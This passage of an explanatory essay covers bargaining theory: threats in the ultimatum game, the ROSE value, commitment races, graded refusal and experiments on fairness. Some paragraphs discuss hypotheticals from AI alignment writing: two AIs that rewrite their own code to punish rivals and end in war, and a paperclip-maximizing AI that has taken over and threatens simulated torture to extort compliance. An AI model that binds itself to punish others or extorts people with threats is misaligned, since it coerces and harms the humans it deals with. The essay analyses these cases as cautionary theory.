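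He has also argued against making such threats. If somebody demands $6 of the $10, he would respond with graded refusal. He would not work out what the other player most hates and threaten to bring it about, which he calls inverting their utility function. He suggests that one may destroy agents who do this to others, but may not invert their utility functions in return. Otherwise the world could fill up with agents that specialize in finding out what others most fear.

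The distinction depends on what each side would have had without the other, which isn't always clear. When two farmers share a lane and one stops maintaining it, he may be withholding help from his neighbour or damaging something she relies on. The distinction is easier to draw in the $10 game, because neither player owns the money until they agree.

### How a threat can change the fair division

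Equal division and the Nash solution both measure gains from the no-deal outcome, so a player who can make that outcome worse for the other can increase her own "fair" share. Suppose the responder can make the proposer lose $4 whenever they fail to agree, at no cost to herself. A deal is then worth $14 more to the two of them than no deal, so each should gain $7. She gets $7, and he gets $3 because his gain is measured from a $4 loss.

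In general, a threat that would cost him *h* dollars and her *c* dollars if carried out adds (*h* − *c*)/2 dollars to her share, so she gains by making any threat that would cost him more than it would cost her. If she adopted the resulting share as her standard of fairness, she would refuse offers of $5 and $6 as too low.

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to bargains that involve threats, and Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, gave that extension a firmer foundation. The extended theory may correctly predict what ruthless bargainers will agree on, but Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, describes an ugly consequence of using it as a standard of fairness. A player who acquires a way to do $1,000 of harm at no cost to himself can demand $500 for not using it, so everyone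 has a reason to invent worse weapons.

Diffractor first suggested counting only the fallback plans that each side would want to carry out if talks failed. Then no one would gain by threatening harm only to influence the talks. But a game can have many pairs of such plans, with no obvious way to choose between them.

A commenter objected that dismissing a threat because nobody would want to carry it out is the kind of reasoning that updateless decision theory rejects. An updateless agent can adopt a policy of carrying out a threat for the same reason that she can adopt a policy of refusing $1. If her refusals are credible even though each one costs her money, a threat can be credible too.

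### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value for players who can pay each other. An example shows how it differs from a division based on threats. A café owner is choosing between two streets. He would earn $8 on the first. On the second he would earn only $4 but bring $6 of business to a bookseller there, so the pair would have $10 to share instead of $8.

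The ROSE value averages the results of two imaginary negotiations, and each player has the initiative in one of them. The player with the initiative makes a move and pays the other just enough to cooperate, assuming that the other wants only the best available result. The other player then offers to guarantee the initiator's gain in exchange for the plan with the largest combined payoff, and keeps the rest.

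If the bookseller has the initiative, she pays the café owner the $4 he would lose by choosing the second street, and keeps $2. If the café owner has the initiative, he can secure $8 by himself, so she offers him $8 in total to choose the second street. She keeps $2 in both cases, so her ROSE value is $2.

The table compares this with the CoCo ("cooperative-competitive") value of Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai, in which each player picks the fallback plan that most improves their position relative to the other.

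| What the bookseller can do | Her CoCo value | Her ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Only pay him | $1 | $2 |
| Cost him $100 in whichever street he chooses | $51 | $2 |
| Cost him $100 only if he chooses the first street | $6 | $4 |

The threat in the second row adds $50 to her CoCo value, and the café owner would have to pay most of that out of his own pocket. It adds nothing to her ROSE value, because the harm would reduce his earnings equally in both streets and he would still need $4 to prefer the second street. For cases like the first row, where one player can do nothing except pay, Diffractor proved that ROSE is the only value that meets five conditions. One of them is that the power to destroy the other player's payoff, whatever that player does, should make no difference.

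ROSE also gives $5 each in the $10 game, even if the responder can cost the proposer $4 when they fail to agree. With or without that power, each can ask for at most the whole $10. The no-deal outcome matters only when it limits what a player can demand. If the proposer would have $2 without a deal, the responder can't ask for more than $8, so he gets $6 and she gets $4.

In the third row, the bookseller still gains from a conditional threat, which harms the café owner only if he does what she dislikes. Diffractor concedes this weakness. When she has the initiative, he now chooses the second street without payment and she keeps all $6. When he has it, she gets $2 as before, so she averages $4. But making the threat larger doesn't help her once it exceeds the $4 he would lose by moving. Threatening him with $1,000 of harm would get her no more than threatening him with $100, so she has little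 reason to look for worse threats. Diffractor later reported finding a different solution that provably avoids the problem, though much of it still needed working out.

ROSE has other oddities. A commenter described a baker who has already baked a loaf and can only sell it to one customer or throw it away. Under ROSE, the customer owes him a cent, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar. To cover his costs, he would have to agree on a price before he started baking.

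Perhaps a fair standard should take some conditional threats into account. A homeowner who says he will fight any burglar is making one, and few people would want burglars to disregard it. A policy of refusing low offers is also a conditional threat, since it costs the proposer money only if he makes a low offer, so proposers who ignored all such threats would ignore it too. A responder who wants proposers to heed her refusals, but won't pay someone who threatens to break her windows, has to distinguish withholding a deal from destroying what somebody already has.

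## Why committing first can stop paying

A commitment influences the other player only if they learn of it before settling their own plans, so both players have a reason to commit quickly. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when both do.

His argument is about agents who choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. He calls them consequentialists, in a narrower sense than moral philosophers use. They don't care how their options arose, even if someone left them with bad ones out of malice.

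Kokotajlo describes consequentialists as both "cowards" and "bullies". They are cowards because a responder who learns that the proposer has bound himself to offer $1 takes the dollar, and bullies because a proposer who expects this binds himself. The responder can do the same to him by binding herself to refuse anything below $9, if he learns of this before he makes his offer. Concern for their reputation usually restrains such agents. A consequentialist child, for example, won't hand over lunch money if doing so would invite more bullying. But when enough is at stake, or reputation matters little, the player who commits first can take nearly all the money.

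### What "first" means

"First" refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other, not to clock time. That order can differ between agents, and a consequentialist gives in to any commitments it knows of when it chooses.

Suppose the responder commits in February to refuse anything below $5, and the proposer commits in March to offer $1. If he knew about her commitment when he made his, hers came first, and he should have offered $5. If neither knew about the other's commitment, neither came first, and they both get nothing. If she had worked out in January what he was going to do in March, his commitment came first, even though he hadn't made it yet. A responder who gives in to commitments she foresees would then have spent February preparing to accept $1.

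Learning about other agents is therefore risky for a coward, because she may discover commitments she will give in to. Committing early avoids that risk but means deciding in ignorance. Consequentialists would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing sooner.

*The Commitment Races problem* applies this to updatelessness too. An agent that becomes updateless in effect makes many commitments at once, based on what it believes at the time. Consequentialists therefore have a reason to become updateless as soon as possible, perhaps before they know enough to choose good policies.

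In Kokotajlo's example of a disaster, two AIs each think about game theory for a while and then rewrite themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, find that their rules conflict and end up in an all-out war. Under the same two standards in the $10 game with the tax, the responder would insist on $5 and the proposer on $6.67.

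Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might not see this coming, because the pressure to commit pushes it to act early, when it understands less than it later will. AIs may also find it much easier than people to bind themselves, because they could do it by changing their code. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, but the threat was harmless because she had no way of making herself do it. Kokotajlo doesn't think disastrous commitments are the most likely outcome, and he labels his post "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held".

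### What an early commitment earns

Racing to commit helps a player only if the other gives in. Suppose the proposer commits to keeping a certain amount before the responder has thought about the game. The table shows his average gain against a responder who always gives in and against one who uses graded refusal with an exponent of 1.01.

| He commits to keeping | She always gives in | She uses graded refusal |
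|---|---|---|
| $6 | $6.00 | $4.99 |
| $7 | $7.00 | $4.98 |
| $8 | $8.00 | $4.98 |
| $9 | $9.00 | $4.97 |

A fair offer would have left him $5. If the responder gives in, committing to keep $9 earns him an extra $4, as long as he commits before she does. Against graded refusal, the same commitment loses him three cents on average, and it doesn't matter when he makes it, because her chance of accepting depends only on the offer.

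Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, considers a proposer who has bound himself to offer $4 whatever the responder does. The responder accepts slightly less than five times in six, as she would if he had made the offer freely. If she accepted committed offers more often than free ones, proposers would have a reason to commit. Samin adds that an agent's decision doesn't have to depend on when it learned something. Even if the responder knows that he committed before she had made any plans, she can still answer as she would have planned to. A CDT or EDT responder would accept the committed offer.

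Yudkowsky made the argument from the proposer's side in a reply to Kokotajlo. If a responder threatened to leave them both with nothing unless she got $6, he would offer her $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6. She would average slightly less than $5, so she would do no better than by asking for $5, and committing earlier wouldn't help her. He concluded that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when an opponent seems committed, and he expected the correct version of this reasoning to cover every case. He later explained that he was describing what a solution should look like and could not derive one from first principles. Critics deny that the argument generalises, because the player making the demand can be just as unwilling to respond to incentives.

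Kokotajlo agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably avoid these races. He worried that people might build AIs that don't meet that standard. An expert asked today to define rationality would probably offer CDT, EDT or game-theoretic best response. An AI might also learn to reason in one of these ways early in its development, and be caught in a race before it could improve.

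Graded refusal also works only if a refusal ends the game. A proposer who can try again might offer $1 and, if the responder refuses, offer $5. He keeps $9 five times in nine and $5 the rest of the time, for an average of about $7.22. One suggestion in the discussion of Samin's post is to refuse every unfair offer until the proposer's last one, then accept or refuse that one at random. But a proposer may have an honest reason to come back with a better offer. For example, he may have tried to make a deal elsewhere and done worse than he hoped. The responder often can't tell this from a bargaining tactic, so she risks either encouraging low first offers or missing a deal that would benefit both.

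### The $9 problem

Updateless decision theory gives the responder no reason to settle for $5, as she has so far. Suppose she faces a CDT proposer who predicts her answers perfectly and makes whatever offer leaves him with the most. Yudkowsky describes how an updateless responder might first look for a policy that gets her all $10 and find none. She then looks for one that gets her $9 and finds "refuse anything below $9". The proposer sees that any lower offer would leave him with nothing, so he offers $9.

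The argument for refusing $1 therefore also supports refusing $8. The figure of $5 came from a standard of fairness, which she had to add to her decision theory.

The responder's plan to commit first fails if the proposer reasons as she does. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* describes a game in which Adam offers Becky a share of $100. Adam might be tempted to commit to offering one cent, and Becky to refusing anything below $99.99. But the paper notes that each has probably met an opponent who made a similar commitment, so both leave with nothing.

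If updateless agents do whatever they would have bound themselves to do, two of them seem to be stuck in what Yudkowsky calls "precommitment warfare", where neither has an obvious way to go first. In 2016 he reported that nobody had derived a solution from scratch in any plausible formal system. He informally suggested having the proposer also answer unfair demands at random.

### The proposer's defence

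The proposer's defence is graded refusal with the roles reversed. If the responder refuses anything below $9, he offers her $9 slightly less than 5/9 of the time (about 55%), so that she averages less than $5. The rest of the time he can offer $5, which she refuses. The table gives the limit on how often he can meet each minimum she might set.

| Her minimum | Highest chance of his meeting it | Her average | His average |
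|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

He could also refuse to offer more than $5, but then he would get nothing from a responder with a higher minimum.

The proposer's defence is as hard to carry out as the responder's refusal. When the roll requires him to offer $5, he knows that she will turn it down and that he could still make a dollar by offering $9. A CDT proposer would offer $9, so the defence works only for a proposer who is updateless or has bound himself in advance.

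Each player can now make the other's greed unprofitable. The table assumes he meets a $9 minimum 55% of the time.

| | She uses graded refusal | She refuses anything below $9 |
|---|---|---|
| **He offers $5 and uses his defence** | $5.00 each | $0.55 for him, $4.95 for her |
| **He commits to offering $1** | $4.97 for him, $0.55 for her | Nothing for either |

She loses five cents by demanding $9 if he uses his defence, and he loses three cents by committing to offer $1 if she uses graded refusal. Neither can avoid the loss by committing sooner, so neither gains from racing to commit first.

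More generally, a player's policy affects what kind of opponent does best against her. If she gives in to anyone who is visibly immovable, her opponent does best to become immovable and make sure she notices. A policy that gives him the most when he visibly chooses a fair division gives him a reason to do that instead.

These two policies need the players to share a figure for the fair division, but they don't show that $5 is the right one. If both players thought the responder deserved $7, they could recalculate their policies around $7, and racing would be just as pointless. Yudkowsky compares the fair division to a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to. Under his proposal, a player can't gain by thinking she deserves more or less than others think she does.

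Stuart Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining method can both always avoid waste and give players no reason to lie about their preferences. Yudkowsky therefore accepted that players with different figures would waste some money.

### What people do when they can commit

Economic theory often predicts demands as extreme as the responder's $9. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, analyses a game in which each player can either stay flexible or pay to commit to a take-it-or-leave-it demand. In the one-shot version, any player who commits in equilibrium demands the entire surplus. A smaller demand would gain less against a flexible opponent and would still fail against one who had committed to taking everything. If both players commit to incompatible demands, they destroy the surplus.

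Pei finds a more hopeful result for repeated bargaining in which each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. If players are patient enough, then in some equilibria they can lose almost nothing to conflict as the cost of committing approaches zero.

People in the laboratory are less greedy than the one-shot theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena divide €12 with a new partner in each of 16 rounds. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. One group played an ordinary ultimatum game. In another, the responder first committed to a minimum, which the proposer saw before making an offer. In the last group, both players committed at the same time, and then the proposer made an offer.

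A self-interested responder who can bind herself should demand €10, because that leaves the proposer with the €2 he would get anyway. None of the responders did, and most chose minimums close to €6, an even split. Proposers were bolder when they had the equivalent advantage in the ordinary game. Seven of them claimed €10 or more, 39 times in all.

When both players could commit, the proposer had no selfish reason to commit. He could wait to see the responder's minimum and match it, whereas a commitment of his own might clash with hers. Proposers committed anyway. In the final rounds, nearly all commitments on both sides were for €5 or €6, and very few clashed. By then, agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than in the ordinary game.

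So players who commit at the same moment don't have to collide. But the students had an obvious fair division and 16 rounds to learn what others demanded, while Kokotajlo's two AIs had different standards and committed long before they met. The experiment also provides no evidence that the students used anything like graded refusal. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities best explain the results.

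### Claims made at the same moment

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* offers a way to limit the damage when simultaneous claims clash. In its example, two sides claim shares of a pie without seeing each other's claims. Unlike players in the ultimatum game, each side can destroy part of what the other takes.

Suppose each side claims 51% of the pie and applies two penalties to the other, a cap and a shortfall penalty. The cap destroys anything the other side takes above 49%. The shortfall penalty destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which the share of the side applying it falls short of 51%.

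They start with 50% each, and the cap reduces both shares to 49%. Each side is now 2 points short of its claim, so it destroys 1 more point of the other's share, which leaves 48% each. They are then 3 points short, so the shortfall penalty rises to 1.5 points and leaves them with 47.5%. As *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* shows, the next steps are 47.25% and 47.125%, and the shares approach 47%. The sides can skip these steps by solving for the share *x* at which the penalties balance:

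*x* = 49 − 0.5(51 − *x*)

This simplifies to *x* = 23.5 + 0.5*x*, so *x* is 47.

The two claims exceed the pie by only 2%, but the sides together lose 6% of it. The loss grows with the overlap. If both sides claim *c*% and cap the other at what remains, each ends up with (200 − 3*c*)%, so two claims of 55% leave 35% each, and two claims of 60% leave 20% each. The loss also grows with the rate of the shortfall penalty, because each side punishes the other for punishing it. If the rate were 0.9 instead of 0.5, two claims of 51% would leave each side with only 31%.

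The cap alone would waste less, but it wouldn't discourage greed. Suppose one side claims 70%, hoping that the other will claim only 30%. If the other side claims 51% instead, the cap leaves the greedy side with 49% and the other side with 30%. The greedy side would have got the same 49% by claiming 49%, so it loses nothing by trying for 70%.

With the shortfall penalty, the greedy side is left with 28% and the other with 9%. Claiming 70% instead of 49% now leaves the greedy side 21 points worse off whenever it misjudges its opponent. If it guesses right, it gains only about 11 points, because the proposal also lets the sides share whatever their claims leave over, and claiming 49% against an opponent who asked for 30% would have given it about 59%. So if every opponent claims either 30% or 51%, claiming 70% does better on average only when at least about two-thirds of them claim 30%.

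The shortfall penalty has the same purpose as the exponent of 1.01 in graded refusal, but it sacrifices much more value, especially when the two sides have badly misjudged each other.

### Refusing to look

The pie proposal requires each side to choose its claim before it sees the other's. Its author thought an agent could still take its time deciding, as long as it didn't look at the other side's commitment or use so much computing power that the other side could no longer predict it.

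Schelling had noticed much earlier that being out of reach can help a negotiator. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a selection of quotations from his book, includes his example of a business that uses a collection agency to recover debts. The agency passes on the demand for payment, but the business is not there to hear the debtors' pleas or threats.

A blindfold could do the same for a driver in Chicken. If she can't see the other driver throw out his steering wheel, throwing it out can't make her swerve, so he has no reason to do it if he knows she is blindfolded.

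The blindfold stops her from learning about his commitment, but he can still learn about hers. By putting it on, she in effect commits to acting on what she already believes, and he can adapt to that. Wearing it is therefore another way of trying to commit first. If both drivers wear blindfolds, each has to guess what the other will do, and they may still crash.

The experiment suggests how much it matters whether proposers can see responders' minimums. In the ordinary ultimatum game, Chlaß and Miettinen had responders name their minimums without seeing the offers, so the offers couldn't influence the minimums. But proposers couldn't see the minimums either, and responders lowered them over time. In the last round, responders whose minimums were visible set them about €2.70 higher than those whose minimums were hidden.

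A responder who uses graded refusal doesn't need to avoid learning about a commitment, because knowing about it doesn't change her answer. Refusing to look is a precaution for someone who would give in if she looked. It also prevents her from learning what the other side considers fair before she chooses her own claim.

She also can't entirely avoid thinking about the other side, because she needs some idea of what proposers tend to demand to choose a sensible minimum. If her idea is accurate enough, it influences her in the same way as seeing the commitment would. A cowardly responder who correctly expects a committed $1 offer will choose a minimum of $1 without looking. The pie proposal initially gave a 75% chance that agents could avoid imagining each other this accurately, or could commit to ignoring what they had imagined.

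Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* explains that a player who refuses to look could still add an exception to her policy, giving in to any opponent who had irrevocably committed himself before he could know about the exception. This would spare her some pointless clashes, and it wouldn't seem to encourage anyone, since these opponents had not been counting on it. But if players in general reasoned this way, they would benefit from committing irrevocably after all, provided they did so without knowing that they would benefit. The author still thought that the penalties could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster, but no longer thought that refusing to look would end the race.

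## Proposers that cannot respond

Suppose the proposer is a rock with "$9 for me" written on it. A responder who accepts gets $1. If she refuses, she gets nothing, and the next responder will find the same words on the rock. The policy-value formula gives the common-sense answer, which is to accept, because the chance of a $1 offer is 100% under every policy and refusing only costs her a dollar.

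Nobody disputes this about real rocks, but it seems to reward anyone who can become like one. If responders take $1 from a rock but hold out for $5 from a person who thinks about how they will answer, that person could gain $4 by making himself unable to think about it. Other proposers would notice this too, and they would all be racing to commit again. In the 2025 discussion of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a commenter argued that refusals deter commitment races, and the post's author expected believers in such races to raise this objection.

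### The decision behind the rock

The commenter replied that a refusal "punishes the prior decision to be unfair". If a proposer turned himself into a rock to get $9, the responder is bargaining with the person he was before the change, who could take her policy into account even though the rock can't.

Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction between a robot and a field. The robot is a responder whose code rejects every offer below $9. If somebody designed it, he would offer it $9 at most 55% of the time, as he would with a person who made the same demand. But a farmer whose field yields little grain shouldn't leave the crop to rot because his share is unfair. Nobody set the size of the harvest by predicting his reaction, and refusing it won't make the next harvest any larger.

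Yudkowsky argues that it would be unstable to treat the robot like the field just because its code may be a single line that doesn't reason about anything. An agent that can rewrite itself could replace its own code with that line and collect $9 from everyone who makes allowances for simple programs.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* opens with a story about an agent that only looks like a rock. In 2050, people simulate a world where an AI that cares only about paperclips has taken over. The AI has guessed that someone might simulate it, so it announces that it will one day simulate them and torture them unless they make paperclips for it. They check its code and find that it would carry out the threat.

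The AI's demand is fixed by the time people read its code, but the AI chose that demand by predicting what they would agree to. It would not have threatened people who had already bound themselves to resist. So a proposer that can't change its demand now may have been very responsive when it chose it.

According to the post, every rock-like agent is either stupid, and so has little bargaining power, or the creation of something more intelligent, which is then the real bargaining partner. This leaves out agents that are both powerful and thoughtless. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which bound themselves to rival standards of fairness long before they met, could have great power and still be unable to reconsider. Refusals could have deterred them only if, before binding themselves, they had considered how others would react.

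A proposer might also hide the fact that he used to be a person. The commenter thought this trick would stop working if it became common. If most of the rocks that responders meet used to be unfair proposers, responders will suspect every rock, even those that seem never to have been people.

### Boulders and delegates

The same question applies to physical dangers. If a boulder rolls down a hillside toward a car, the driver should swerve, because a habit of swerving doesn't cause more boulders to fall. But if someone pushed the boulder to clear the road for himself, he did it because drivers swerve.

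Even then, refusing to swerve may be a bad policy. Suppose the person pushing the boulder loses 1 point for doing so, but gains 5 if the driver swerves and nothing if she doesn't. Drivers would have to swerve less than one time in five to make pushing boulders unprofitable. In the version of Chicken with a 100-point crash, a driver could deter her opponent while still swerving about 97% of the time, because he, unlike the person on the hillside, would suffer in the crash too.

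Suppose the driver loses 1 point by swerving and 100 by crashing. If she swerves only one time in five, she loses about 80 points on average for each boulder that comes anyway. She would do better by always swerving unless her policy prevented nearly 99% of boulders. Responders in the ultimatum game lose much less by refusing. Refusing a $1 offer costs the responder $1 and the proposer $9, and he can't avoid that loss by putting a rock in his place.

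The proposer can't avoid it by sending a delegate either. Suppose he sends an employee with orders to offer $1 and no authority to discuss it. The employee can't respond, but the proposer chose the orders and will collect the $9 if the offer is accepted. If the responder uses graded refusal, as she would if he made the offer himself, he would do better to have the employee offer $5.

Using delegates without authority does seem to work in everyday life. A company may expect its customer-service staff to refuse refunds and never refer a complaint to a manager. But a caller who wants a refund is in a weaker position than a responder in the $10 game. The company already has the money, so the caller's refusal to accept its answer costs the company nothing unless the caller can take future business elsewhere, and a manager with full authority could be just as stubborn.

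Other demands are fixed for reasons unrelated to frightening anyone. If a tenant doesn't pay, her landlord may evict her because someone else would pay for the same flat. If she treats this as a threat and refuses to pay on principle, she loses her home and the landlord finds a new tenant.

In the $10 game, a proposer with a good outside option could look just as stubborn. If he can get $8 elsewhere, a deal with this responder adds only $2, and an offer of $1 gives her half of that gain. She should check what he would get without a deal before she concludes that he has made himself unable to respond to her refusal.

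### How many proposers have to respond

A responder usually doesn't know which kind of proposer she is facing. Suppose a share *s* of proposers base their offers on her policy, offering $1 if she accepts everything and $5 if she doesn't. The rest offer $1 whatever she does.

If she accepts everything, she gets $1 from every proposer. If she always refuses $1, she gets $5 from the responsive proposers and nothing from the others, for an average of 5*s* dollars. That is more than $1 when *s* is above 1/5. Under graded refusal, she also accepts about five in nine of the fixed offers, so she averages

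5*s* + (1 − *s*) × 5/9

This is more than $1 when *s* is above 1/10.

| Share of proposers who respond | Accept everything | Always refuse $1 | Graded refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.56 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.78 |
| 10% | $1.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| 20% | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.44 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.50 | $2.78 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $4.50 | $4.56 |

So graded refusal does better than accepting everything as long as fewer than nine proposers in ten are rocks. The requirement is stricter when the low offer is larger, because the responder then loses more by refusing it and gains less from getting a fair offer instead. For a low offer of *l* dollars, always refusing pays when *s* is above *l*/5, and graded refusal pays when *s* is above *l*/10.

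| Low offer | Share needed for total refusal | Share needed for graded refusal |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | 10% |
| $2 | 40% | 20% |
| $3 | 60% | 30% |
| $4 | 80% | 40% |

If she could tell the two kinds of proposer apart, she could do better by taking the dollar from every rock and refusing low offers from everyone else. With half of proposers responsive, she would average $3.00 instead of $2.78, a gain of 22 cents. But if the responsive proposers found out and all disguised themselves as rocks, she would be back to $1.00, which is $1.78 less than the original $2.78.

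The exemption is worthwhile only if proposers disguised as rocks make up less than a tenth of all the rocks she meets. This puts a number on the commenter's argument about suspicion, but it also shows the argument's limit, since proposers can get away with the disguise as long as real rocks outnumber them by more than nine to one. The number who can do so grows with the number of real rocks.

Perhaps she can see through some disguises, but a proposer's disguise fools her with probability *t*, in which case she accepts his $1 offer. If she applies ordinary graded refusal when she catches him, he averages nearly $5 when caught and $9 when not, so the disguise is almost always worth trying. To deter him, she has to be stricter with the impostors she catches, accepting their offers at most (5/9 − *t*)/(1 − *t*) of the time, which is 44% if one disguise in five succeeds. If more than 5/9 succeed,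 she can't deter him even by always refusing the impostors she catches.

### Rocks that did not expect her to give in

The exception for proposers who bound themselves before they could know about it is harder to deal with. The post's author called this exception a potentially fatal flaw. The responder gives in to such proposers and earns a dollar each time she meets one.

Updateless decision theory doesn't by itself rule this out. If these proposers would have offered $1 whatever her policy was, accepting has the higher value under the policy-value formula, just as it does with a real rock. We therefore need to check whether their offers are really independent of her policy.

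A proposer who hears about the exception and then binds himself to benefit from it doesn't qualify for it. But a proposer might benefit without having heard of it. Suppose he thinks responders give in to rocks with probability *t*, and expects nothing from those who don't. Binding himself to keep $9 is then worth 9*t* dollars on average, so he does it if *t* is above 5/9. If sensible responders tend to reason their way to the exception, a proposer who understands them will estimate *t* to be high. His choice therefore depends on the kind of reasoning this responder used, even though he doesn't know what she decided.

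Binding oneself can also become more common even when no proposer estimates the benefit. In an evolutionary model where responders make the exception, proposers who blindly bind themselves keep $9 while fair proposers keep $5, so the blind ones become more common in the next generation. They all qualify for the exception because none of them expected to benefit, but they are numerous only because responders make it. Under graded refusal, they would average slightly less than fair proposers and gradually disappear.

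So a responder should consider both what a particular proposer knew when he bound himself and whether there would be fewer proposers like him if responders refused. The exception is safe to apply to a proposer who would have bound himself even if certain that everyone would refuse, such as a fanatic or someone who misunderstood the rules. With most others, it is open to exploitation, even if no individual is exploiting it deliberately.

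A responder's policy can influence even a proposer too simple to simulate her, if he can anticipate the simpler parts of her thinking, as the post suggests. He doesn't have to anticipate much. The proposers in Nowak and colleagues' simulation only kept track of accepted offers. In a single game with a stranger there is no such record, so a simple proposer would have to go by how similar people have behaved.

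This gives the responder a reason to keep her policy simple. A proposer can easily learn that she accepts $1 about five times in nine, whoever offers it. If she makes exceptions for accidents, honest misunderstandings and unwitting rocks, he may need a mind as complicated as hers to work out which one applies to him, and a policy he can't predict won't deter him. But a proposer who can't form any expectation about her at all is no different from the field, and she should take his dollar if she can be sure that he is such a proposer.

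### Do people refuse choices or outcomes?

Experimenters can test whether people distinguish between rocks and unfair proposers by keeping the offer the same and changing what else the proposer could have offered. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) describes an ultimatum game in which the proposer chose between two divisions. With the sums scaled to $10, one division always gave the proposer $8 and the responder $2, while the other varied.

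| What the proposer could have offered instead of $2 | Responders who refused $2 | Proposer's average gain from offering $2 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 44% | $4.48 |
| $8 | 27% | $5.84 |
| No alternative | 18% | $6.56 |
| $0 | 9% | $7.28 |

Responders refused about five times as often when the proposer had passed up an even split as when his only alternative was to offer nothing. If they had cared only about the final division, they would have refused equally often in all four games.

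In the first game, responders refused $2 often enough that a proposer would earn more on average by offering an even split, provided responders always accepted it. Only 31% of proposers offered $2 in that game, compared with 73% in the game where the alternative was to give away $8.

Yudkowsky thinks these results suggest that people behave like agents who know that others are reasoning about them. An agent who follows a logical decision theory would accept $2 from a proposer who can't offer more, since no policy could get her a better offer. Most people did accept in that situation. He adds that people, unlike such agents, don't know each other's decision procedures, so they may be following an instinct that evolved because it worked.

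Two of the rates don't fit this explanation well. When the proposer had no alternative, refusing couldn't have influenced him, yet 18% of responders refused. When the alternative was to give away $8, a proposer who couldn't tell responders apart would have preferred it only if they refused the $2 offer more than 75% of the time. The actual refusal rate of 27% cost responders money without giving the proposer a reason to change his choice. Responders may simply have resented a selfish choice, and resented it less when the only other choice was unfair to the proposer.

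Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory of reciprocity*, model people who care about both the division and the choice behind it. In their model, a responder accepts a $2 offer with probability 5/(12ρ) if the proposer could have offered an even split, and 5/(12ερ) if he had no choice, with both capped at one. ρ is the strength of her wish to repay kindness and unkindness, and ε is how much she minds an unfair division that nobody chose. ε ranges from zero, where only the choice matters to her, to one, where only the division does.

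The acceptance rates in the first and third games were 56% and 82%. If all responders were alike, ε would be 0.56/0.82, or about 0.68, so an unfair division would bother them about two-thirds as much when the proposer had no choice. Real responders differ, so this figure is only a rough guide. A responder who refused purely to influence proposers, however, would have an ε of zero. An earlier version of the experimental paper, *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, likewise concluded that neither intentions alone nor payoffs alone could explain the data.

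Other experiments have also found refusals where nobody chose the unfair offer. Falk and Fischbacher report that when Sally Blount had offers drawn at random, responders accepted them much more often than offers from a proposer, but still refused some of the worst. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, report that some of Blount's responders also refused very low offers made by a third party.

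Responders care about what the proposer knew as well as whether he had a choice. In an experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser, which Fehr and Schmidt also describe, players divided 100 chips that were worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money gave the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal splits of the money much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the difference in value and could therefore have meant the offer to be unfair.

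Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the four games with 50 psychology students. In a second experiment, with 45 participants, the proposer no longer chose between the two divisions. The table shows how many participants refused the $2 offer.

| The other possible offer | Proposer chose | Proposer did not choose |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | 37% |
| $8 | 42% | 33% |
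| None | 14% | 22% |
| $0 | 18% | 15% |

Taking away the proposer's choice reduced refusals by 23 percentage points in the game where $5 was possible. But participants still refused $2 more often in that game than when no other offer was possible. People therefore seem to compare an offer with what they might have received, even when nobody is to blame for the difference. This comparison may explain part of the gap that Falk and colleagues found.

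*There's Something about a Fair Split* reports a much smaller effect of choice. Participants refused 33.2% of unfair offers when a human proposer controlled the decision and 30.5% when a computer took over. The other available offer made a far bigger difference. Participants refused 47.3% of the time when it was an even split and 18.6% when it was worse than the offer they received.

Fehr and Schmidt describe another experiment by Falk and colleagues that comes closer to testing deterrence. Proposers could offer either $5 or $2. In the standard version, a refusal left both players with nothing, and responders refused 56% of the $2 offers. In the other version, a refusal took only $2 from each player. A proposer who offered $2 would keep $6 even if the responder refused, which is more than the $5 he would get from an even split. The threat of refusal could no longer give him a reason to be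 fair, and the refusal rate fell to 19%.

Responders might have refused less often because they saw that refusing wouldn't deter anyone. But refusing also now cost the proposer only $2 instead of $8, and it no longer made the players' payoffs equal. The 19% who still refused gave up $2 without gaining equality or influence, which Fehr and Schmidt count as evidence of a taste for punishment.

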